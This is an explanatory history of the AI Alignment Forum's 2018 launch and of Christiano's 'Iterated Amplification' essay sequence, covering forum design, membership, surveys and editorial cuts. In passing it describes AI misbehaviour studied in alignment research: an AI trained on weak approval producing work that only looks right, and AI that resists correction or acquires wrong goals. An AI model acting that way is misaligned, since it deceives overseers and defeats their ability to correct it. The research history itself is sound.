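# The 2018 launch of the AI Alignment Forum and its iterated amplification sequence

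## What was iterated amplification, and where could one read about it before 2018?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as their operators intend. The team behind LessWrong, an older and more open discussion site, launched it on 29 October 2018. Between November 2018 and February 2019, the forum republished essays by the researcher Paul Christiano, with a new preface, as a sequence titled "Iterated Amplification". LessWrong and the forum use "sequence" to mean a set of posts in a fixed order. Some of the essays dated back to 2014, and Christiano had first published them in several places.

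Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge. He finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017, then worked on alignment at OpenAI and came to run its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. He did the PhD in the theory group at UC Berkeley, according to his personal site, and wrote the earliest essays while he was a graduate student.

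### Supervising work that people cannot judge

Christiano set out the difficulty in *The steering problem* (2014). Researchers can state exactly what it means for a machine to predict or plan well, but not what it means for one to be useful. His example is a capable AI running an academic conference. Its owners could try to write down everything that makes a conference good, but their wishes are too many and too varied. They could have it imitate successful organisers, but it would never do better than them and would probably do worse. Or they could tell it to maximise their satisfaction with the event. The result would then depend on how they measured satisfaction. A thorough evaluation would add greatly to the cost, while a quick one would produce a conference that does well on superficial measures.

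Christiano thought the obvious remedy, keeping people in charge and using the machines as assistants, was appropriate for weak systems, but he expected it to break down for strong ones. A million people would struggle to oversee a billion machines, and engineers who had to handle individual Google searches would slow the service down unacceptably. In his third example, the most relevant to what came later, a physics undergraduate oversees a team of world-class physicists. She may not be able to follow their reasoning, in which case her approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Training an AI on such approval would teach it to produce work that looks right to her.

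Iterated amplification is meant to give the overseer, the person or system whose judgments direct an AI's training, enough help to judge the AI. It starts with a person and an AI weak enough for that person to judge. In the amplification step, the person uses many copies of the AI as assistants, splits a hard question into easier ones, hands these out and combines the answers. The group can handle questions that the person could not handle alone, but it is slow and expensive. In the next step, distillation, a single faster AI is therefore trained to imitate the group or to produce work that satisfies it. Copies of the new AI become the assistants, and the cycle repeats. The overseer is supposed to grow stronger along with the AI at each round. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, posted on 22 October 2018, a week before the forum opened, described the idea as in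 its "very early stages", with experiments only on simple toy problems.

### Two essays and where they appeared

Christiano worked towards this proposal in public, mostly in short essays. *The steering problem*, which began as a standalone document, asks whether one can use black-box access to human-level abilities to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. "Black-box" means that the programmer can use the abilities without seeing how they work. Christiano defined "useful" precisely by imagining a particular person, Hugh, and a black box H that simulates him. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a task if anyone with a project that uses H for the task can efficiently turn it into one that uses P, without much more time, computation, human labour or side effects.

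He announced the document in a short post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) research forum, which the AI Alignment Forum later replaced. Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, also hosted a full copy. *Recent AI safety work*, a LessWrong post that Christiano crossposted from another of his blogs, "ordinary ideas", mentioned it too.

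What readers learned about the steering problem depended on where they found the document. In it, Christiano argues for early work partly because the problem might turn out to be surprisingly hard. In his entry on MIRI's forum, he reported that he had since lowered his estimate of its difficulty and now suspected it was a smaller share of the whole safety problem than he had thought. He went a little further in his LessWrong notice, writing that he had become much more optimistic about solving versions of the problem soon, and that he took this mostly as a sign that it "fails to capture the hardest parts of AI safety". He made these significant qualifications in the announcements, while the Arbital copy kept the original argument.

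The second essay, *Approval directed agents*, dates from 1 December 2014. Christiano put it on Medium, a general blogging platform, and told readers of MIRI's forum that he was doing so "as an experiment", because Medium made it easier to comment on single sentences. He suggested keeping big-picture discussion on the forum. Readers did as he asked, which split the discussion between the two sites. One commenter on the forum called the proposal really interesting and promising, but added that most of their inline comments on Medium were more critical.

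The essay describes a human, again called Hugh, and an AI called Arthur. For each action available to it, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action after long consideration, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano called Hugh the overseer, a term that stayed in use. An approval-directed agent like Arthur has no goal of its own, and Christiano hoped that small mistakes in setting it up would make it sluggish rather than hostile. The drawback is that Arthur does something only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how well Arthur can act. Christiano proposed raising Hugh's abilities step by step. Arthur could advise Hugh during the rating, or could itself act as overseer for a more powerful successor. This is recognisably an early form of iterated amplification, though the essay does not use the name.

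A fuller explanation of the same idea, useful to anyone trying to understand amplification, appeared in a comment thread under the LessWrong notice, which was a list of links. A reader asked how Arthur would differ from a computer upload of Hugh. The reply, evidently from Christiano, was that the overseer can use the agent's help in deciding what to approve of. With unlimited computing power, the result would resemble a person who can create copies of himself and see their answers at once, while the copies delegate to further copies.

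### The blog

Medium became Christiano's main outlet. He last updated an Arbital page for the blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016. At that time the blog's address on Medium was "ai-control", it had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and Arbital held copies of forty-one of its essays. By March 2018 the blog was at ai-alignment.com. It was the closest thing the agenda had to a central source, and in July 2018 a guide to Christiano's work still referred readers there for most of his writing on the subject.

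The Arbital index, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, gives a fair idea of what a newcomer faced. It lists forty-one titles in a single column under a one-line description of the blog, with no grouping or introduction. *Approval directed agents* is second, and *The steering problem*, which states the question that Christiano said had motivated his alternative to goal-directed behaviour, is eleventh. Another entry is "Humans consulting HCH", a title that means nothing to someone who has not read the essay. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and refers to an idealised person who can put questions to copies of the same person, each of whom can do the same. None of the forty-one titles contains the word "amplification".

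Christiano also kept introducing new terms, although he had apologised on MIRI's forum in 2014 for adding to the nomenclature. About a year after the first essay on approval, he restated the proposal in *Abstract approval-direction* because its advantages and problems had become clearer to him. In it he renamed the person whose considered judgment counts "the human operator". A further essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which is missing from the index of forty-one, gave what he described as his current version. He also introduced "act-based agents" as a wider term for systems that serve their users' short-term preferences, including approval-directed agents.

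The wording of the steering problem changed as well. In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano asked how to use some powerful AI capabilities to engineer a system that is "both efficient and aligned with human interests". The question no longer mentioned Hugh, the human used as the yardstick in the first version. The term "AI control", which was also the blog's name, gave way to "AI alignment", whose definition varied too. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding, Christiano took it to mean building systems that "robustly advance human interests". His narrower definition, which the sequence would adopt, requires only that the AI be trying to do what its operator wants. An incompetent system could meet this definition without meeting the broader one.

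Old claims also stayed online after Christiano had dropped them. In his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, he considered building an AI by black-box search, which means trying out many possible agents and selecting those whose behaviour looks intelligent. He argued that this probably could not produce approval-directed agents, and he thought it an unlikely route to AI anyway. He later changed his mind and wrote in a note on the essay that such agents could probably come from powerful black-box search or from gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. He hoped to publish a clear version of the newer work by the end of 2016. *Concrete approval-directed agents* accordingly starts from a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm. But Arbital's copy of the 2014 essay has the old section without the note. A reader who stopped there would have concluded that Christiano's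 approach did not apply to the kind of machine learning then making the fastest progress, although he had come to regard that case as his main priority.

Criticism, like the essays, was scattered across several sites. In an Arbital comment thread, Christiano responded to MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had objected that Christiano was too optimistic about how well act-based agents would tolerate errors. Wei Dai, one of Christiano's most persistent critics, commented on the Medium blog. By 2018, Issa Rice had compiled a list of the discussions between Christiano and Dai. The EA Forum's short biographical page, *Paul Christiano*, includes that list among its references.

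Ben Pace of the LessWrong team later commented under Christiano's republished *The Steering Problem* (2018) that when he read these posts around the time of the sequence, he would understand a particular detail very clearly but not see why it was interesting. He added that many people had long been "very confused about the motivation of Paul's research". Pace worked for the site that published the sequence, so he was not a neutral judge of the need for it, but his account fits the state of the archive.

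### Explanations by other people

Two people tried to supply the missing overview in the first half of 2018. Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised the whole scheme in a guest post on ai-alignment.com. On 5 March, Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team linked to it from LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (habryka, 2018). He called it "very understandable and quite compelling" and asked for permission to copy the full text across. A later guide for newcomers, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, describes Cotra's short piece as easy to understand but limited in scope and thin on detail.

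In July 2018 Alex Zhu published *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a long set of objections with answers. Zhu had been "very confused" about the agenda himself and wrote the FAQ after asking Christiano for clarification many times. Earlier drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked him to correct before endorsing the result as a reasonable account of his views. Since a motivated reader with direct access to Christiano made such errors, the essays alone were probably not enough for most other readers. Zhu singled out the misconception that the agenda consists only of running an assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating. This omits the parts meant to keep the system aligned, such as inspecting how the new AI reaches its decisions.

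Zhu did not intend the FAQ as an introduction and recommended Cotra's summary instead. He directed readers interested in earlier debate to Yudkowsky, two pieces by the researcher Jessica Taylor, various LessWrong threads and Dai's comments on the blog. His answers rely on the essays throughout. In answering whether a group of aligned assistants stays aligned when they work together, which he called an open question in the agenda, he referred readers to five more essays.

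## Why was the AI Alignment Forum created, and how did it work at launch?

MIRI, which works on the mathematical theory behind advanced AI systems, had set up the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for its own line of research. By 2018 that site had become awkward to maintain, and researchers with other approaches had no comparable place to talk. The LessWrong team had just rebuilt its site, and the AI Alignment Forum ran on the same software.

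### MIRI's forum

Published accounts disagree about when the older forum began. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka wrote in October 2018 that MIRI had maintained it "for the past two years", which would mean it began in 2016. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry, *AI Alignment Forum*, says "around 2015". The evidence supports the most precise date, 4 November 2014, which comes from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That date is based on the site's first post, a welcome by the MIRI researcher Benja Fallenstein, which was labelled "969 days ago" when someone checked it on 30 June 2017. Counting back from that day gives 4 November 2014.

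The 2015 date refers to the public opening. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced the site on 18 March 2015 and said it had been "privately active for several months". Only the writing had been private, since anyone could read the forum from the beginning. Habryka's figure of two years looks like a slip.

Fallenstein wanted a place for technical work on topics such as decision theory and corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that does not resist correction. LessWrong had hosted some of this discussion, but the subject had never quite fitted there. MIRI also had a backlog of results it had not written up. According to Fallenstein, the mathematics was easy enough to write down, but each result needed a long explanation before an outsider could see why it mattered. Readers who already shared the background did not need most of that explanation. In *A forum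 for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, MIRI similarly described the planned site as a place for people to get up to speed on each other's ideas and receive quick feedback on drafts.

*New forum for MIRI research* (2015), which announced the site to LessWrong's users, gives a less flattering reason. When MIRI sent academics to LessWrong to read about decision theory, the academics wondered why LessWrong also hosted discussions of polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

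The earlier forum admitted new writers in stages, and the 2018 design adopted much of this approach. An outsider could sign in with a Facebook account and post a link to something written elsewhere, which only members could see at first. After one member "Liked" the link, other members could reply, and after a second Like everyone could see it. Outsiders who linked to good work of their own received permission to post and comment directly. MIRI's team had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians.

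The range of topics there was narrow. In *Welcome new contributors* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire asked for work on MIRI's technical agenda and closely related subjects. He listed futurism, effective altruism and non-technical philosophy as off-topic, along with general advances in AI and machine learning that weren't applied directly to the agenda or a related subject.

Some LessWrong users objected at once. One called the forum an "anti-rationalist ivory tower" and complained that nobody had a place to discuss practical safety together with practical AI. The critic thought that theory and engineering usually advance together, so a forum that kept engineers out would produce theory with no bearing on real machines. A commenter who worked for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI defended the rule. They said that an argument that deep learning can or cannot learn human values would be welcome,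 but a report on how well deep learning performs at standard tasks would not. They also thought it made sense to solve the problem first for a computer with unlimited power and only then for a real one.

This was a dispute about how to do alignment research, and MIRI had built its forum around one side. Christiano posted there, but his later work started from the kind of machine learning that LaVictoire had put at the edge of the forum's scope.

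### The rebuilt LessWrong, the beta and the launch

Meanwhile, LessWrong was also being rebuilt. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) credits Habryka with most of the work, with help from Eric Rogstad, Harmanas Chopra, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and the announcement's author. The new version opened for public testing on 20 September 2017. Users with more than 1,000 karma, the score earned from votes on posts and comments, would then decide whether it should take over the old address. If they had refused, LessWrong would probably have become an archive.

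According to *LW migration announcement* (2018), 102 people voted to migrate the site and 15 to archive it. Fewer than a third of the 376 eligible users voted. The switch began on 22 March 2018, so by spring the LessWrong team had a modern forum supported by full-time staff.

For several months, the team and the people behind MIRI's forum discussed whether the same software could run a site for alignment researchers. Arnold announced a beta on 10 July 2018, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject (Pablo, 2022). It started as a closed test, with a few administrators sending invitations. The developers had copied over some suitable LessWrong posts so that the site would not be empty, and they called the project "a fairly major experiment".

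The AI Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October 2018, after what Habryka described as two months of open beta. He announced the launch in a guest post on MIRI's blog, where he also said that the team planned to shut down the old forum over the following weeks. The team had worked with MIRI to import all of the old forum's content and redirect its web addresses, so existing links, such as those to Christiano's 2014 notices, would still work.

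The development team at launch was Habryka, Pace, Arnold and Jim Babcock. They thanked the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, EA Grants, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad for the support that had made the forum possible. They were also talking to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, about supplying moderators, but had not confirmed any when the forum opened.

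### The argument for a new site

In July the developers gave mostly practical reasons for replacing MIRI's forum. Parts of its design made it difficult to maintain, and new researchers were hard to bring in. They also wanted the new forum to have a wider scope. They called "agent foundations", the study of what an ideal reasoner would look like in mathematical terms, "one particular paradigm", and said that researchers in other paradigms needed to be in contact with each other too.

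By October they had a broader case. Alignment research already appeared in many places, including the blogs of OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team, MIRI's forum, Christiano's ai-alignment.com, and LessWrong, but they thought none of these suited a conversation among the 50 to 100 people then working in the field. A company blog publishes finished work by its own staff. Where discussion did take place, readers could not tell what a writer expected them to know already, and readers of Christiano's scattered essays had the same problem.

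The developers also put the new forum's membership at 50 to 100 people, the same figure they gave for the size of the field. They evidently hoped nearly everyone in the field would join.

The developers' first priority, which the EA Forum quotes in full, was to avert catastrophe from unaligned AI. They believed that this would take many researchers at many organisations, with significantly different approaches, and that these people needed a way to coordinate. The developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. A forum now seemed more promising to them because it allowed faster and more comprehensive peer review, which would help the field settle on good standards and methods.

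They offered no evidence that a forum is better than a journal at reviewing work, and there are reasons to doubt it. A journal editor asks particular people to referee a paper and can chase them for a report, whereas a forum post gets a review only if somebody chooses to write one. Forums may also be slow on some subjects. In 2014, a commenter under Fallenstein's welcome post warned that highly mathematical discussions tend to lack the quick exchanges typical of forums, because proposals take so long to write, read and digest, and urged contributors not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be responding.

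The case for the forum is stronger for ideas that no journal would print. The developers' rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would bring up at a workshop, or with a colleague in the lab, would also make a suitable post or comment. Such conversations normally stay within one building. Putting them online would let people at other organisations join in and beginners see how researchers argue before reaching a finished result.

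Habryka described making it easier for new people to start technical alignment research as a core goal of the design. Established researchers, however, wanted to talk without explaining the basics each time. The developers thought most scientific fields face this tension, and they tried to resolve it by connecting a restricted site to an open one.

### How a post and a comment travelled

Suppose a DeepMind researcher who is a member of the AI Alignment Forum publishes a post there about supervising AI systems. Members can publish without review, according to *Welcome and FAQ*, a later edition of the forum's guide. The software automatically copies her post to LessWrong and marks the copy to show where it came from. It also copies the comments that other members leave on the forum.

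A student who is not a member of the forum finds the post on LessWrong and notices a flaw in the argument. He can log in to the forum because the two sites share accounts, but he sees a notice that he is not a member, and he cannot comment there. He can comment on LessWrong, where his comment immediately appears next to the researchers' copied comments. Somebody who reads only the forum will not see it.

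If a member thought a LessWrong comment was good, she could promote it so that it also appeared on the forum. The commenter kept control of the comment and could answer members who replied to it. Members could promote whole LessWrong posts in the same way. In the July version only an administrator could do this, but by October the developers had shared the work and the power with members.

Promotion would also give the student a second karma score. LessWrong showed two scores for every user, post and comment. The larger combined votes from both sites, and the smaller counted only karma from the AI Alignment Forum, which displayed only that score. The developers wanted the smaller score to reflect what technical researchers thought of a contribution, regardless of its popularity with LessWrong's general readership. Outsiders like the student also had a small influence on it, because a single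 promotion let them vote on forum content before they could post there.

He might eventually become a member. If members often promoted his work and gave it significant karma, the software would recommend him to the moderators, who would decide. He could also fill in a short application form on the site, which the developers meant for regular LessWrong contributors with good work to show and for full-time researchers in neighbouring fields. The developers expected to add people "rarely and slowly". They were seeking moderators from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, who would also be able to invite members, because people inside those organisations knew the researchers better than a team of web developers could.

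These rules gave outsiders more freedom than MIRI's old site, where their links stayed hidden from the public until two members approved them. Outsiders could now publish whatever they liked immediately, but only on LessWrong. Researchers might not notice what they wrote, because the system relied on members to look through LessWrong's comments and promote the good ones, and members had no particular reason to do so beyond interest or goodwill.

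The researchers had few objections to the link with LessWrong. The developers surveyed the people they had invited to the beta and received 34 replies. Respondents rated whether the integration would lead them to contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The median was 3 and the mean was 3.7, and only one person answered below 3.

### Complaints during the beta

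One ordinary LessWrong user was less comfortable, commenting under the July announcement that they hated the "even more explicit status stratification" the new forum brought to the site. Only people approved by a moderator received the special tags, marked with the Greek letter omega, and the votes that went with them. The commenter asked the developers to at least hide this from everyone else. They rather liked the idea of LessWrong as a collection of specialist communities, though, and wanted a way to filter out alignment posts.

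GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, met the request for a filter by adding a separate view for AI Alignment Forum posts, which delighted the commenter. The complaint about status was harder to satisfy, because the ranking was meant to show busy researchers at a glance which contributions other researchers valued. Another user suggested that everyone should one day be able to define their own karma scores, in which case the forum would simply be LessWrong as seen by one chosen set of people. The second karma score was still displayed at launch.

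The beta also brought a sudden flood of posts, because the developers had opened it on the same day as a writing day at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a training course for prospective researchers. Participants had a full day to turn their ideas into blog posts, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* lists the 28 that resulted. LessWrong normally received five or six posts a day. Readers asked whether the new forum would always be like this, and several said they could not digest so much at once. One pointed out that the writers would lose out too, since each post would get less attention and discussion than if the organisers had spread them out.

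One person involved explained that the writing day was a one-off event, meant to make participants comfortable with sitting down and writing up an idea. The organisers had not expected so many posts, having got about two the year before. They had also hoped that publishing everything together would encourage participants to comment on each other's work, but this happened less than they wanted. When they held another writing day in 2019, they warned readers in advance and promised to bring back a few posts at a time in later roundups.

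A third question was whether people who posted on the forum would see replies left on LessWrong. One person guessed that most would look, because the two communities overlapped so heavily. The developers said they had not settled on the best approach, which would depend on the number and quality of comments. Forum members had so far asked for LessWrong comments to be easier to find, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to read what outsiders wrote.

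The mathematicians had different problems. On MIRI's old site, they could write an essay in their own editor using LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas, and paste in the text with little extra work. The new editor treated every formula as a separate object. One user reported that copies of a formula stayed invisibly linked, so that editing one changed the other, which "made me doubt my sanity for a moment". Habryka answered each report and later added LaTeX support to the site's plain-text editor. By the launch, people could again paste in a whole document, which was important because the site was about to replace a forum for mathematical research.

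### What the first members wanted to read

The developers' survey also asked the beta invitees what they hoped to find on the forum. Respondents had to imagine seeing one post a day, and then say how often they would like it to be of a given kind. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 once every three or four months, 3 once every one or two months, 4 once every one or two weeks, and 5 a third of all the posts they saw. The 34 respondents gave these average scores:

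| Kind of post | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| New theoretical alignment research, typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning alignment research, typical of OpenAI or DeepMind | 4.2 |
| Informal discussion of research methods, assumptions and competing agendas | 4.1 |
| Clearer packaging, explanation or summaries of earlier alignment research | 3.7 |
| Formal discussion of interesting topics with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
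| Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
| Interesting technical ideas clearly unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |
| Typical forecasting of when and how advanced AI will arrive | 2.2 |

The scores understate the differences, because each step on the scale is an increase of roughly two to four times in frequency. By interpolation, a score of 4.4 means about one post a week, 3.7 about one every two weeks, and 2.2 about one every three months. These conversions are rough, and the averages describe only the small group of people who chose to answer.

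Theory and machine learning came out almost equal. This suited a site meant to move beyond MIRI's agenda, under which general machine learning had been off-topic. It also suited Christiano, whose work drew on both.

Repackaged older research came fourth in the survey. Respondents wanted it less often than new results or arguments about methods, understandably, since people already in the field had less need of an introduction. The developers still made introductory material a central part of the launch because the forum was also meant to attract newcomers, who had not taken the survey. They also hoped that experienced researchers would read the introductions and suggest corrections.

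### Three introductory sequences

For the launch, the team arranged three sequences of posts with researchers in the field. Habryka hoped the sequences would become a major way for people to get involved in alignment research. The team planned to publish about one post a day across the three sequences, over six to eight weeks.

The first, *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, examines how to understand an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, whereas most theories place the agent outside. It was the closest to the old forum's interests, and according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI had previously called the subject "naturalized agency". The sequence ran from launch day until 8 November, and a single-piece version followed a week later. *Value Learning*, written and compiled by Rohin Shah of CHAI, examines whether an AI could work out what people want, for example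 from their behaviour, and whether that is the right way to make it safe.

The third was *Iterated Amplification*, the ordered edition of Christiano's essays.

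## What did the sequence contain, and what was changed in the old essays?

Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* (2018) has a preface and 22 posts in five parts. He wrote the preface and a short introduction to each part for the sequence, and took most of the rest from his blog. Twenty of the posts appear under his name. The sequence leaves out more than half of his essays, since Arbital's list alone has 41.

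| Part | Posts, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Opening | Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification (new) |
| Problem statement | The Steering Problem; Clarifying "AI Alignment"; An unaligned benchmark; Prosaic AI alignment |
| Basic intuition | Approval-directed agents; Approval-directed bootstrapping; Humans Consulting HCH; Corrigibility |
| The scheme | Iterated Distillation and Amplification (by Ajeya Cotra); Benign model-free RL; Factored Cognition (by Andreas Stuhlmüller, from a talk); Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts (points to a paper); AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification |
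| What needs doing | Directions and desiderata for AI alignment; The reward engineering problem; Capability amplification; Learning with catastrophes |
| Possible approaches | Thoughts on reward engineering; Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance; Reliability amplification; Security amplification; Meta-execution |

"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards.

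Both posts by other people are in "The scheme". Cotra's is the guest post that Habryka had asked in March 2018 to copy to LessWrong. Stuhlmüller's is the text of a talk about the work of Ought, a non-profit that was gathering evidence on some of the assumptions behind iterated amplification. The post "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" points to a paper of the same title, in which Christiano and two colleagues reported the experiments that OpenAI had publicised a week before the launch.

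### The schedule

The LessWrong team had planned to publish about one post a day across its three sequences for six to eight weeks after the launch on 29 October, with a post by Christiano every two or three days. Each of his posts ended with a notice giving the date of his next one, and usually a second notice naming the following day's post in the three sequences.

Those notices give the planned dates for the first eight essays, and a line at the foot of each gives its original date:

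| Post | Original date | Date announced for the forum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Steering Problem | 2014 | 13 November 2018 |
| Clarifying "AI Alignment" | 7 April 2018 | 15 November 2018 |
| An unaligned benchmark | 11 March 2018 | 17 November 2018 |
| Prosaic AI alignment | 19 November 2016 | 20 November 2018 |
| Approval-directed agents | 1 December 2014 | 22 November 2018 |
| Approval-directed bootstrapping | 21 December 2014 | 25 November 2018 |
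| Humans Consulting HCH | 29 January 2016 | 25 November 2018 |
| Corrigibility | 10 June 2017 | 27 November 2018 |

Christiano arranged the problem statement by subject, so its essays go from 2014 to the spring of 2018 and then back to 2016. The essays on basic intuition are in the order he wrote them.

The timetable for these eight essays kept to the promised pace, with gaps of two or three days and two very short essays on the same Sunday. On the days between, the forum published posts from *Value Learning*, the single-piece version of *Embedded Agency*, and *Fixed Points*, a set of technical exercises by Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat that was not among the three sequences announced at the launch. The plan for 26 November had no sequence post, only an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research.

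After that the sequence slowed down. The notices give 2 February 2019 as the date for "Security amplification" and 8 February for "Meta-execution", the last post. If the forum kept to those dates, the eight essays in the table took fifteen days and the other fourteen took another 73, about five days each. The sequence ended more than fourteen weeks after the launch, whereas even the longest version of the plan would have ended on 24 December.

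The schedule was tight from the start. At the launch, Christiano planned to include 24 essays, which would take roughly seven to ten weeks to publish at one every two or three days. The first essay came out two weeks after the forum opened.

### The draft contents page

GreaterWrong has a copy of an earlier contents page for Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*, from when the sequence was still "upcoming". It has the same five parts and introductions as the published sequence, and it lists all 22 posts that eventually appeared, in the same order. LessWrong's copy of this draft has the introductions but no titles.

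The draft has no preface, but it has more material at the end. Two further essays, "Universality and security amplification" and "Approval-maximizing representations", follow "Meta-execution" in the part on possible approaches. Zhu's FAQ follows as an appendix. Its four parts cover the goal of the research, how it would produce aligned systems, whether such systems would still be useful, and the current state of the work.

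Christiano gave no reason on either contents page for dropping this material. Everything he dropped would have come after the final post, as one would expect if the sequence had stopped early. It was running late by then, so he may have decided it was long enough, but that is a guess.

The FAQ is the more noticeable omission. Readers with doubts could have consulted it after 22 posts written mostly by the proposal's inventor. It remained available as a separate post, but readers who followed the sequence to its end would not find it there.

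For a while, the sequence's contents page stopped before "Security amplification" and "Meta-execution", although notices at the foot of the posts showed that both belonged to the sequence. A LessWrong reader later noticed the omission, and the page now lists both.

### The preface and introductions

Christiano wrote in the preface that the sequence was meant to convey the intuitions behind iterated amplification, define the method and present some of the important open questions. He expected it to be most useful to people who wanted a fairly detailed understanding and were "looking for something more structured than ai-alignment.com", his own blog.

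He also said that readers should afterwards be able to follow most public discussion of iterated amplification. He hoped the essays would be useful for thinking about alignment in general, even to readers who never thought about amplification again.

Christiano wrote that the essays would be easier for people with a working knowledge of machine learning, statistics and online learning, the study of learners that must make predictions as examples arrive one at a time. Familiarity with other work on alignment would help too. He thought readers without this background could reasonably start anyway and skip any detailed discussion that depended on it. The sequence therefore introduced one research agenda to people who already knew something about the field, a slightly more advanced audience than the beginners the LessWrong team had in mind when it commissioned introductory sequences.

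In the preface, Christiano described iterated amplification as a preliminary research programme and listed the hopes on which it depends. He offered it only as a way to align scaled-up versions of current machine learning, not as a solution to every problem with AI. Still, he thought it was the most concrete framework then available for that purpose.

The default is to read the posts from beginning to end. Christiano wrote that each post after the problem statement should stand on its own and address a basic question raised by the earlier ones. He told readers not to expect a big reveal. Anyone bored by the problem statement could skip it, but he warned those who found the later parts uninteresting that "it's probably not going to get any better".

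Christiano offered two other routes through the sequence. Some readers might prefer to start with "The scheme", which describes the method, and jump back when they couldn't see what was happening or why. He still recommended that they read the earlier parts afterwards. People who already understood iterated amplification could look for unfamiliar details in "What needs doing" and "Possible approaches". He also warned that the posts contain many links to each other and to outside essays, and that these don't always follow the order of the sequence. Anyone reading in order was supposed to be able to ignore them.

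The introductions to the five parts total fewer than 200 words, but they contain several judgements that would have been hard to get from the blog. Christiano wrote that the problem he was trying to solve is "both narrower and broader than you might expect". He thought the basic intuitions might be more important than the scheme built on them, although he had expressed the intuitions much less formally. He also counted the gaps listed under "What needs doing" among the most important open questions in alignment.

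His longest introduction is to "The scheme", which he called the core of the sequence. The first four posts in that part describe variants of the same idea from different perspectives, and he advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest and skim the others. He singled out "Benign model-free RL" as the general outline, into which different algorithms can be slotted. On the blog, readers had to work out for themselves which essays restated others.

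Christiano kept four explanations, two of them by other people, and told the reader that they overlap, rather than merging them into one as a textbook author probably would.

Christiano suggested that some readers of *Iterated Amplification* begin with "the third section". GreaterWrong's copy of the final contents page numbers the parts from 0 to 4, so the third section is numbered 2 there.

### What the abridgement removed from "The Steering Problem"

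The contents page describes the sequence as "curated by Paul Christiano", which is more accurate than "edited". He selected, ordered and introduced the essays, and cut one of them heavily. Several others still contained out-of-date remarks and references to neighbouring posts on the blog when they went onto the forum. An editor preparing a single work would normally have fixed these.

The essay he shortened is *The steering problem*. According to a note at the end, the forum's version is an abridgement of the 2014 document, most of which later posts in the sequence have superseded. The full copy on Arbital has four numbered sections, and the forum's version keeps well under half of the text. It stops near the end of section 2, before a passage on "scaling down", and omits section 3, on objections, and section 4, on possible approaches.

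Christiano changed little in the part he kept. He replaced "this document" with "this post" and removed the section numbers from the headings. In the argument for starting work early, Arbital's copy has a general remark about the difficulty of scaling up a field quickly. The forum's version instead has the more specific point that this difficulty matters most if people may eventually want to put much more effort into the steering problem.

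He overlooked two references to the missing sections. One reads "in section 4 we discuss possible approaches to the steering problem". The other sends readers to section 3 for reasons not to work on the problem, and lists four questions covered there: whether work done now is likely to be relevant, whether there is anything concrete to do, whether researchers should wait until they can run experiments, and whether adequate incentives to solve the problem already exist.

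The forum's version omits these sections, and the reference to them was inaccurate even before the abridgement. In section 3 of the full document, Christiano considers whether work on idealised abilities will apply to real AI, and he answers the question about concrete work. But he does not separately discuss incentives or waiting for experiments. He also discusses an objection that is not on the list, about why machines need any autonomy at all.

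Christiano explained the cuts by saying that later posts cover the same ground, which is mostly fair. The passage on scaling down is about building an AI from low-level functions like those of the human brain. He warned that such a system's goals might be as hard to predict as human goals, some of which are far removed from the evolutionary pressures that produced them. "An unaligned benchmark", two posts later in the sequence, uses the same comparison with evolution to explain how training could produce an AI with the wrong goals.

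The same is true of the objection about autonomy, which includes the example of an undergraduate overseeing world-class physicists. As part of that objection, Christiano added that keeping people involved would slow things down, so without coordination the more autonomous operations would probably outcompete the others. He makes a similar argument in "Prosaic AI alignment" about developers who agree to handicap their AI systems. Anyone who breaks such an agreement gains an economic advantage, and a few defectors might rapidly overtake an honest majority. "An unaligned benchmark" covers the difficulty of overseeing actions whose reasons people cannot follow, though the physics example was simpler and more vivid.

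Other omitted material has no obvious replacement nearby. Section 4 begins with a survey of existing research that might help, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior. The forum's version leaves out this survey, so it gives little sense of who else was working on the problem or how their approaches compared.

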